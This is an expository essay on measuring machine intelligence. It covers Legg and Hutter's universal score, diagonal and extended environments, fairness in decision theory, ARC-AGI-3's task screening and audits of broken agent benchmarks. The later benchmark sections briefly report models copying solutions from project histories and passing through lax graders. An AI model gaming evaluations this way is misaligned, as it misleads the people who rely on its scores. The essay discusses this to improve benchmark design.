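Alexander and colleagues also prove that if an agent scores strictly higher than every agent whose behaviour is slightly different, it must be deterministic in every situation it can reach. An agent that chooses at random at some point is in effect a mixture of two slightly different agents, one a little more likely to press left and the other a little more likely to press right. Its score is the average of theirs, so at least one of them scores no lower. Randomising protects an agent to some extent from its own diagonal environment and helps against an adversary that adjusts to the new agent, but Υ uses the same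 environments and weights for every agent.

### Whether a negative score means low intelligence

No agent can score below 0 on Legg and Hutter's original scale, but on a symmetric scale every agent with a positive score has a dual with an equally large negative one. Alexander and Hutter expected these negative scores to be the main objection to their proposal. They replied that if intelligence is the ability to collect large rewards on average, an agent that collects large punishments should have a negative score.

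Alexander and Hutter also consider the opposite view, that an agent with a large negative score may be intelligent and merely prefer punishment. Getting all 20 questions wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting them all right. Someone who does so has almost certainly not been guessing, because the chance of doing it by luck is less than one in a million. They quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who tries to lie may tell the truth by accident, whereas someone who knows the truth can lie consistently.

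This view fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A tester who accepts it could use the absolute value of Υ instead of Υ itself. Alexander and Hutter do not choose between the two. They regard Υ as a measure of performance and its absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

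The absolute value has a drawback that follows from the result on mixtures. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to seek rewards or punishments, and then pursues its choice with great skill, scores 0 under both measures. The two agents it mixes may both have high absolute scores, so a mixture's absolute score can be far below the average of its parts' absolute scores.

Neither interpretation fits the stay-or-switch agent on the rigged symmetric machine. Its negative score doesn't mean it seeks punishment, since it follows an ordinary rule for seeking rewards. Taking the absolute value is no better, because it would rate the agent as highly as its dual when both scores come mainly from an environment designed around one of them.

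If an agent's score were known to be negative, its owner could benefit by reversing the rewards the agent sees, which turns it into its dual. But no general method can determine the score's sign on every symmetric machine. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that first gives a reward of 0.01, then waits for the agent to enter the code of a computer program. If the agent does, the environment gives −0.51, runs the program, and gives a final reward of 1 if the program ever stops. The total is 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't.

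An agent that enters the code only if the first reward is positive loses just 0.01 in the dual. On a symmetric machine where this environment and its dual dominate the score, the agent's overall score is therefore positive exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether there is any symmetric machine on which the sign of the score can be computed.

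## Environments that react to what an agent would have done

A diagonal environment contains a fixed copy of one agent, so it always defeats that agent, but other agents can do well in it. A tester could instead give the environment the code of whichever agent is being tested. At each step, the environment runs that code on the history so far and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's action differs from the output. A deterministic agent always does what its code outputs, so every deterministic agent gets 0.

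Randomising helps. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, and the environment's run of the same code tosses its own coin, the two choices differ half the time. With |A| actions, an agent can expect a reward of at most 1 − 1/|A| per step, which it gets by choosing every action with equal probability. With ten buttons, the random agent averages 0.9, while any deterministic learner averages 0. A stricter version could reward only the agent's least likely action, as diagonal environments do for agents that randomise, and no agent could then expect more than 1/|A| per step.

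### Why Υ leaves these environments out

Legg and Hutter's definition already excludes this environment, because it allows an environment to respond only to the history. Agents with the same history must therefore receive the same rewards, or have the same chances of receiving them. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* also restricts environments in this way.

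No environment in Υ can treat two agents differently when their histories are identical, but the environment that runs the player's code does so at the first step. Suppose two agents both press left, one because it always does and the other because its coin came up heads. The first gets 0, and the second has a 1/2 chance of getting 1.

Υ includes a version of this environment for each deterministic computable agent and leaves out only the single environment that does the same to every player. For example, replacing "the player's code" with the code of the stay-or-switch agent gives that agent's diagonal environment, which is an ordinary environment.

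For deterministic agents, the exclusion makes no difference in this case. They all get 0 at every step, as they would in an environment that never gives a reward. Running a deterministic agent's code on the actual history reveals only the action the agent is about to take anyway, so the environment gets new information only by running the code on a history that hasn't happened.

### Extended environments

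Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately admit environments that do this. Let x stand for a percept and y for an action. An ordinary deterministic environment computes the next percept from the history:

x(n+1) = μ(x₁y₁ ... xₙyₙ)

An extended environment also takes the agent π as an input:

x(n+1) = μ(π, x₁y₁ ... xₙyₙ)

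An extended environment can run the agent π on any history, real or imaginary. Ordinary agents can interact with it without modification. Alexander and colleagues point out that adding extended environments with suitably bounded rewards to Legg and Hutter's sum would give a broader version of Υ.

"Extending Environments to Measure Self-Reflection in Reinforcement Learning" defines self-reflection as acting partly on the basis of what one would do in hypothetical situations. It compares an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. A player who may look inside without penalty has a reason to do so. In an extended environment, the rules depend on the player, so the player has a reason to examine itself.

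An ordinary environment couldn't get the same information by letting the agent try one path, then rewinding and sending it down another, because the agent would remember the first path and might act differently on the second.

### A reward for ignoring rewards

One such environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the action it would have taken had every earlier reward been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that works out the rule and starts ignoring rewards is still responding to them, because it ignores them only as long as it is rewarded for doing so.

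Under this rule, the stay-or-switch agent first presses left, as it would have done anyway, and gets 1. It then presses left again and gets −1, because it would have switched to right if the first press had given 0. Next it switches to right, as it would also have done after a reward of 0, and gets 1. The rewards keep alternating between 1 and −1, so they average 0.

Alexander and colleagues also run every environment with its rewards negated, so an agent that ignores what happens scores 0 overall. The table shows the long-run average rewards of four agents in this environment and its negated version. The figures follow from the definitions and are not in the paper.

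| Agent | Reward for ignoring rewards | Opposite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay-or-switch | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Stay-or-switch with a "reality check" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Presses left until punished, then right forever | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with the diagonal environment and its dual, the scores in the two environments cancel out for an agent that ignores rewards but not for the stay-or-switch agent. The agent in the last row does almost perfectly in both. In the original environment, it is never punished and always presses left. In the opposite one, the first punishment makes it switch to right. With rewards of 0 it would have stayed with left, so from then on the environment rewards it for responding to rewards.

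Alexander and colleagues propose a modification to agents called the reality check. Before acting, the modified agent checks that it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever. In real play, a deterministic agent always passes this check, so the modification changes nothing in any ordinary environment, and the original and modified agents have the same Υ. The modification changes only how the agent behaves when an environment runs it on an imaginary history.

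For the stay-or-switch agent, the imaginary history soon contains a press that the agent would not have made if its rewards had been 0. From then on, the simulated agent always presses left. The environment therefore rewards left and punishes right, and the real agent soon learns to press left.

### A button that pays to press and costs to want

In another environment, the agent passes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which have a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. In a room without one, whatever the agent does, it gets −1 if it would have pressed a button had there been one, and 1 if it would not.

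Pressing every button gives an average reward of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and never pressing gives 1/2. Yet in a room with a button, pressing always gives the higher reward and does not reduce later rewards. Alexander and colleagues tested Q-learning and three standard methods for training neural networks (DQN, A2C and PPO). After 100,000 steps, their average rewards were −0.45, −0.47, −0.50 and −0.24, respectively. An agent that tossed a coin at each button would average 0, so all four learned to do worse than chance.

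*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a theorem by Bell and colleagues that helps explain this. They proved that agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one in which no action looks like a mistake once the environment has responded to the policy. Never pressing is not ratifiable, because an agent that never presses could always get 1 instead of −1 by pressing the button in front of it. Q-learning and DQN learn the values of actions. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions more directly, but they also favour actions followed by higher rewards.

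An agent could do well here without reflecting on its own behaviour, though Alexander and colleagues think such reflection is necessary. It could press every button for 1,000 rooms, press none for the next 1,000, and compare its average rewards. It would find a difference of about 1 per room without knowing why. The environment still requires an agent to evaluate whole policies.

### Newcomb's problem and a baby

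Alexander and colleagues also programmed a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In the programmed version, a copy of the agent makes the prediction. The standard learners quickly found that taking only the opaque box was better.

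This only seems to conflict with the theorem. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because once the million is there, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more. But the copies in these tests have the same training as the player and use the same list of random numbers, so they make the same choice as the player even when it experiments. The player therefore always gets $1 million for one box and $1,000 for two, as it would in an ordinary environment with two buttons. If the predictor knew only the player's probabilities, a player that usually took one box and occasionally tried both would sometimes get $1,001,000, which would encourage it to take both more often.

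Extended environments can also add the other agents that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted in a test. An ordinary environment needs a long program to include a sophisticated second agent, but an extended environment can use the tested agent's code for that role, so its program stays short however sophisticated the agent is. In one example, the agent is a parent deciding whether to feed a baby, and a second copy of the agent, with its own rewards, decides whether the baby laughs or cries. In another, the agent plays Hibbard's prediction game against its own code.

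Alexander and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in nature. An animal's relatives have minds much like its own, so asking what it would do in their place can help it predict them.

### Scores on 25 environments

Real learning programs keep a memory that changes with training, so an environment has to train a separate copy of a program on an imaginary history to determine what the program would do after it. In most cases it can keep the copy and train it a little further at each step.

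Two of the original environments did not allow this. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse order. Each new step changes the beginning of that reversed history, so a new copy of the agent has to learn all of it again. Over 100,000 steps, that would take about five billion training steps. Alexander and colleagues replaced both to keep the number of environments at 25.

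They gave the 25 environments equal weight and ran each agent for 100,000 steps in each environment and in its opposite. The table shows the average of five repetitions. The "Simple" agent takes the first action that has never been punished after the current observation, or a default action if every action has been punished.

| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
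| Always the same action | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The reality check raised the scores of all four learners, as Alexander and colleagues had conjectured. Since the check makes no difference in ordinary environments, the gain comes from behaviour that Υ can't measure. The researchers warn against ranking the learners by these results because they tested each with only one group of settings, mostly the defaults.

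Simple scored highest despite having no model of itself, so a high score on this set is weak evidence of self-reflection. In the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, Simple behaves like the agent in the last row of the earlier table and does well in both versions. Alexander and colleagues say it succeeded because the environments, which they chose for theoretical interest, are unsophisticated.

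Alexander and colleagues also concede that someone could write an environment that punishes the reality check, for example by detecting that simulated copies freeze. They call such an environment contrived and expect it to count for little in a measure that gives more weight to shorter programs. Legg and Hutter make the same argument about the game with the gun. In both cases the argument depends on the program lengths, which Alexander and colleagues did not try to measure.

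### The fairness condition

Decision theorists also disagree about which problems count when they compare agents. Causal decision theory tells a player to consider what each action would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, the choice can't change the opaque box's contents, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes functional decision theory, which tells the player to consider which output of its decision function would have the best outcome. The predictor's forecast also depends on that function, so this theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

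Its defenders argue that agents who follow it end up richer. But someone could pay a million dollars to everyone who follows a rival theory, so the comparison has to be limited to certain problems. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. By this definition, it is fair to give $10 to anyone who chooses X, but not to give it only to agents who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet.

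The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper defending functional decision theory and later published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He quotes their claim that the theory does at least as well as its main rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand".

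Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. If "depends" means only that the outcome is evidence about the behaviour, or that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, a third theory often does best. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which functional decision theory does best in many fair problems, but he calls it "tailored to FDT" and finds no independent reason to adopt it.

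Schwarz also pointed out that an engineer who expected someone to punish agents that use functional decision theory would be wise not to build such an agent. A reader replied that no theory can protect its users from this kind of punishment, so it hardly counts against any of them. Schwarz preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however they arose, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test.

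### Applying the condition to the test

A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by specifying exactly what information determines the reward. The table applies Yudkowsky's definition to the environments discussed here.

| Environment | What determines the reward, besides chance | In Υ's class | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal environment of one fixed agent | The history | Yes | Yes |
| Pays for differing from the player's own code | The history and the player's policy | No | Yes |
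| Rewards ignoring rewards | The history and the player's policy | No | Yes |
| Rooms with and without buttons | The history and the player's policy | No | Yes |
| Fines players whose code contains the letter q | The player's source code | No | No |

The diagonal environment is fair because it rewards the same actions whoever takes them. The copied agent always loses, but so does any other agent that acts the same way, whatever its code. A tester therefore can't use the fairness condition to exclude diagonal environments. Giving each agent its own diagonal environment would treat them all alike, but every deterministic agent would then get 0, so the test couldn't be used to compare them.

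In the formal definition of an extended environment, the agent is a function from histories to actions. Two programs that compute the same function count as the same agent, so every environment that fits the definition is fair. An environment that fines agents for having the letter q in their source code doesn't fit, because a programmer could avoid the fine by renaming a variable, without changing what the agent does.

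The wording that Schwarz quotes is stricter about the rooms with buttons. If each room is a separate dilemma, the reward in a room without a button is unfair, because it depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. The reward is fair if the whole series counts as one dilemma, so a tester who used this wording would have to decide where one dilemma ends and the next begins.

The fairness condition can also exclude something worth measuring, such as speed. Alexander and colleagues' library contains an environment that counts the computing steps an agent takes and rewards quick responses. Two programs that always choose the same actions can get different rewards in it, so the environment is unfair unless the tester counts speed as part of behaviour. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test also deliberately gives different scores to fast and slow agents that would choose the same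 actions.

### An agent inside its world

Legg and Hutter could leave the agent's code and speed out of their definition of intelligence because they treated the agent as separate from its world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes this separation as a wall that only observations and actions can cross, each through its own slit. But a real agent runs on hardware that uses energy, gives off heat and can break.

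His example is a box containing ten prizes. An agent can take one prize by an action P, or crack the box open and take all ten by an action X. Working out X requires a great deal of computation. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that overheats gets 0 whatever it does, but otherwise P gives 1 and X gives 10.

An agent that already has X stored in memory can stay cool and get 10, while one that has to compute X may overheat and get 0, even though both choose the same action. No environment in Υ's class can represent this game, because the reward depends on how the agent reached its choice. The game is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition for the same reason, but an agent with a battery or a cooling fan faces a similar problem all the time. A rule against unfair problems makes sense for comparing theories of choice, but a test that adopted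 it would ignore the resources that thinking uses.

The separation also affects agents that approximate AIXI. Soares considers a predictor that includes only hypotheses whose programs take at most t steps between turns. Checking all of them takes the predictor more than t steps, so any world that contains the predictor does too. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

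An intelligence measure for agents that are part of their environment would have to identify the agent and specify what else it could have done. The second task is easy in Υ, because a tester can run the environment's program with a different action. But if the agent is a deterministic part of the environment, the program produces only one action, and it is unclear what would happen if the agent took another. Soares left both tasks as open problems.

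## Screening tasks in current tests of AI agents

Designers of current tests for AI agents write or collect a few hundred tasks and try to remove the bad ones, rather than drawing tasks from all computable environments. Even so, auditors have found widely used tests that reject correct work and others that reward an agent for doing nothing.

### Screening out luck in ARC-AGI-3

Like the tests described so far, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires an agent to learn each environment by acting in it. Each environment is a turn-based game with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

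*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation chose the environments. Developers could rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. They couldn't use letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each environment also had to be new. To check this, the team tested whether a single program could solve two environments and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the environments were probably too similar.

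Software then played the environments at random, for up to 50,000 steps to find trivial wins and for a million steps to check that random play never won any level after the first. Another program mapped the states a player could reach in a level and calculated, or at least bounded, the chance that random play would win, which the foundation limited to 1 in 10,000. If an attempt takes about 100 steps, the million-step run is about equally strict, because its 10,000 attempts would catch a level exactly at the limit about 63 per cent of the time.

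The first level of each environment is a tutorial, and the foundation accepts that random play sometimes wins it. In the environment ls20, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. The first of five levels counts for only a fifteenth of the environment's score.

The limit applies to a player that acts at random, so a level can pass it and still be easy for a slightly better search. Suppose an attempt allows two clicks, and the player must click two particular objects in order, each covering 16 of the 4,096 cells. Random clicks succeed once in 65,536 attempts. If the level contains eight such objects, an agent that has learned to click only on objects, but still picks among them at random, succeeds once in 64 attempts.

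The two best agents in a 2025 preview competition searched in roughly this way. The winner trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search".

In the finished test, the scoring also discourages search. A level's score is the ratio of human actions to agent actions, squared. A run ends once the agent has used five times as many actions as the human, so a search that succeeds just at that limit scores (1/5)², or 4 per cent, for the level.

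### Two people out of ten

The foundation also required that people could finish every environment. It paid members of the public to try candidate environments at a test centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and about 20 minutes for each. Ten people tried each environment, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they saw it. The team returned failed environments to their developers and watched recordings to find where players got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that the team excluded or revised environments that were too difficult. 486 people tested 414 candidates, and the finished test contains 135 environments.

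The foundation describes these environments as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that somebody can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. If only one person in ten could solve an environment, at least two of the ten testers would still succeed about 26 per cent of the time.

The table applies both screens to environments from earlier sections. It assumes that a player must win 14 rounds in a row, that one loss ends the attempt, and that the player can restart, as the human testers could. The foundation did not do these calculations.

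| Environment | Chance that random play wins an attempt | Can people win? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine buttons out of ten win | 23 per cent | Yes | Removed |
| One fixed button out of ten wins | 1 in 100 trillion | Yes | Kept |
| One unmarked door decides all 14 rounds | 1/2 | Yes | Removed |
| Guess the toss of a fair coin | 1 in 16,384 | Only by luck | Removed |
| Diagonal environment of a deterministic agent with two buttons | 1 in 16,384 | Probably | Kept |

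The diagonal environment passes the screening because the same 14 presses win every time, so a player can learn one more of them with each restart. The random-play screen removes the unmarked doors, but it would also remove two doors with a sign, since a guess still wins half the time. A designer who wants to test whether agents read signs has to put many doors in a row.

### Why Chollet limits tests to human tasks

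François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed its tests, had argued for this restriction years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts from the no-free-lunch result and concludes that any intelligence has to suit some range of problems. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the same way as physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than evolution prepared people for, but would die almost anywhere in the universe outside parts of the Earth.

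Chollet argues that intelligence tests hide this because they contain only tasks that people can do. Psychologists also judge a test by how well it predicts things people value, such as success at school. Anyone measuring intelligence therefore has to choose a range of tasks first, and Chollet thinks the human range is the only one that researchers can meaningfully assess at present. A human frame of reference, he writes, is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He rejects both Legg and Hutter's universal scale and "universal psychometrics", a programme by Hernández-Orallo and others to extend mental testing to animals and machines.

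The no-free-lunch result is weak support for this, because it assumes that all problems count equally, and Chollet himself says that the tasks relevant to our universe aren't weighted that way. Υ's dependence on its reference machine is stronger support, because it gives Υ a preferred range of tasks too.

But although a test must choose some range, it doesn't have to choose the human one. It could instead use a reference machine modelled on the physical world, which Legg and Veness suggested. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that, on Chollet's view, human behaviour may become the correct answer to every problem of intelligent behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this, because the rules of each game determine what counts as winning and people set only the number of actions that earns full marks.

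### What human solvability leaves untested

Chollet lists several things that people do badly, including multiplying ten-digit numbers, planning more than a few years ahead and finding their way in four dimensions. His best example is the travelling salesman problem. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very short program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A tester could score that task exactly, but a test limited to what people do well would leave it out.

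The 20-minute ARC-AGI-3 sessions also exclude environments whose consequences take days to appear. Irreversible mistakes are largely missing too. Human testers could restart a level at any time, and ARC Prize says that AI agents had the same options, so a wrong move uses up actions but doesn't permanently prevent a player from completing the level.

The scale also stops near the human level. An environment's score can't exceed 100 per cent, so an agent that finishes every level in half as many actions as humans scores the same as one that matches them. Hibbard's complaint about finite tests also applies here.

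### Tests that reject correct repairs

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to repair a reported fault in an open-source Python project. The agent passes if its repair passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500.

That screening missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). The tests required one particular way of writing the repair in 35.5 per cent of the 138, and checked for things that the description didn't mention in another 18.8 per cent. The remaining 5.1 per cent had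 miscellaneous faults.

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. An agent that fixes the fault but chooses another name fails. This is much like Hutter's two doors, since nothing the agent can see identifies the right choice and it gets only one try. In another problem, the original repair fixed three separate faults, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

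Agents can sometimes solve broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Such a problem can have negative discrimination, because it favours an agent that has seen the answer over a better programmer that hasn't.

The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble solving, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of its 500.

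OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public tasks in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The company estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

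The best models had already passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have passed some with incomplete repairs, since the engineers named lax tests that accept such repairs as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. They may also have passed some by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

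### Credit for doing nothing

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customers' requests for an airline or a shop by following the company's rules and changing its database. The benchmark grades the agent by comparing the final database with the one that a correct response would produce. Some requests, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, break the rules, and the agent should refuse them. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, so an agent that never replies also passes these tasks.

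Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed only 35 per cent of the airline tasks. Some tasks also check whether the reply contains a certain piece of text, so an agent that prints the entire database does slightly better than one that does nothing, passing 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the shop tasks. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, has a similar fault, because the language model that grades the replies accepts an empty one when the right answer is "N/A".

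Testing a random agent could easily miss this, because the agent might cancel somebody's flight and fail. Balancing the test wouldn't solve the problem either, since balance sets only the random agent's score. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the results of trivial agents, including one that does nothing.

The impossible requests are worth keeping because refusing them is part of the job. A designer could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't be refunded. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would put the idle agent at zero, but it would still get as much credit for these tasks as an agent that checked the rules.

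### Broken tasks and hard tasks

An auditor can show that one of these tasks is broken by finding a single correct repair that fails the tests or a single empty reply that passes, without counting how many agents fail the task. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and it should get credit if and only if it has solved the task. If a task meets both conditions and every agent still fails it, the task is hard but not broken.

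Newer audits also distinguish faults in a benchmark from mistakes by an agent. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the auditing program to report faults in the benchmark, not an agent's mistakes on a fair task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and sorts them into real failures, correct work that the grader rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence to decide.

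Failures are a sensible place to look for broken tasks, but an auditor who checks only failures will push scores up. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones. Removing the faulty problems raises its score from 80 to about 96 per cent. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that about 5 per cent of the problems accept incorrect repairs, and an audit of failures would leave most of these in place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* acknowledges that its sample can't show how often benchmarks pass bad work. A company that audits a test of its own models also has an interest in blaming the test for their failures.

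Repairing a defective task keeps its challenge in the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) uses AI agents to collect evidence of defects, label them and propose corrections for the benchmark's maintainers. It describes defects in 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. It also records cases where a task's reference solution or an agent's attempt reached the memory or disk limit. A limit that stops the reference solution is a fault in the task, regardless of how agents perform.

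ARC-AGI-3 removes environments because people do badly on them. This rule follows from its stated goal of comparing AI with human learning, since an environment that nobody finishes provides no complete human baseline. However, the rule removes clear games that are beyond human ability along with games whose rules are obscure.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the whole series as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Screening for games that are hard for AI is riskier than screening for games that are easy for humans. If designers dropped games because AI agents could win them, a low score would partly reflect that selection. The acceptance rules in *ARC-AGI-3* concern people and random play, although the foundation also used early results from AI agents to guide the design.
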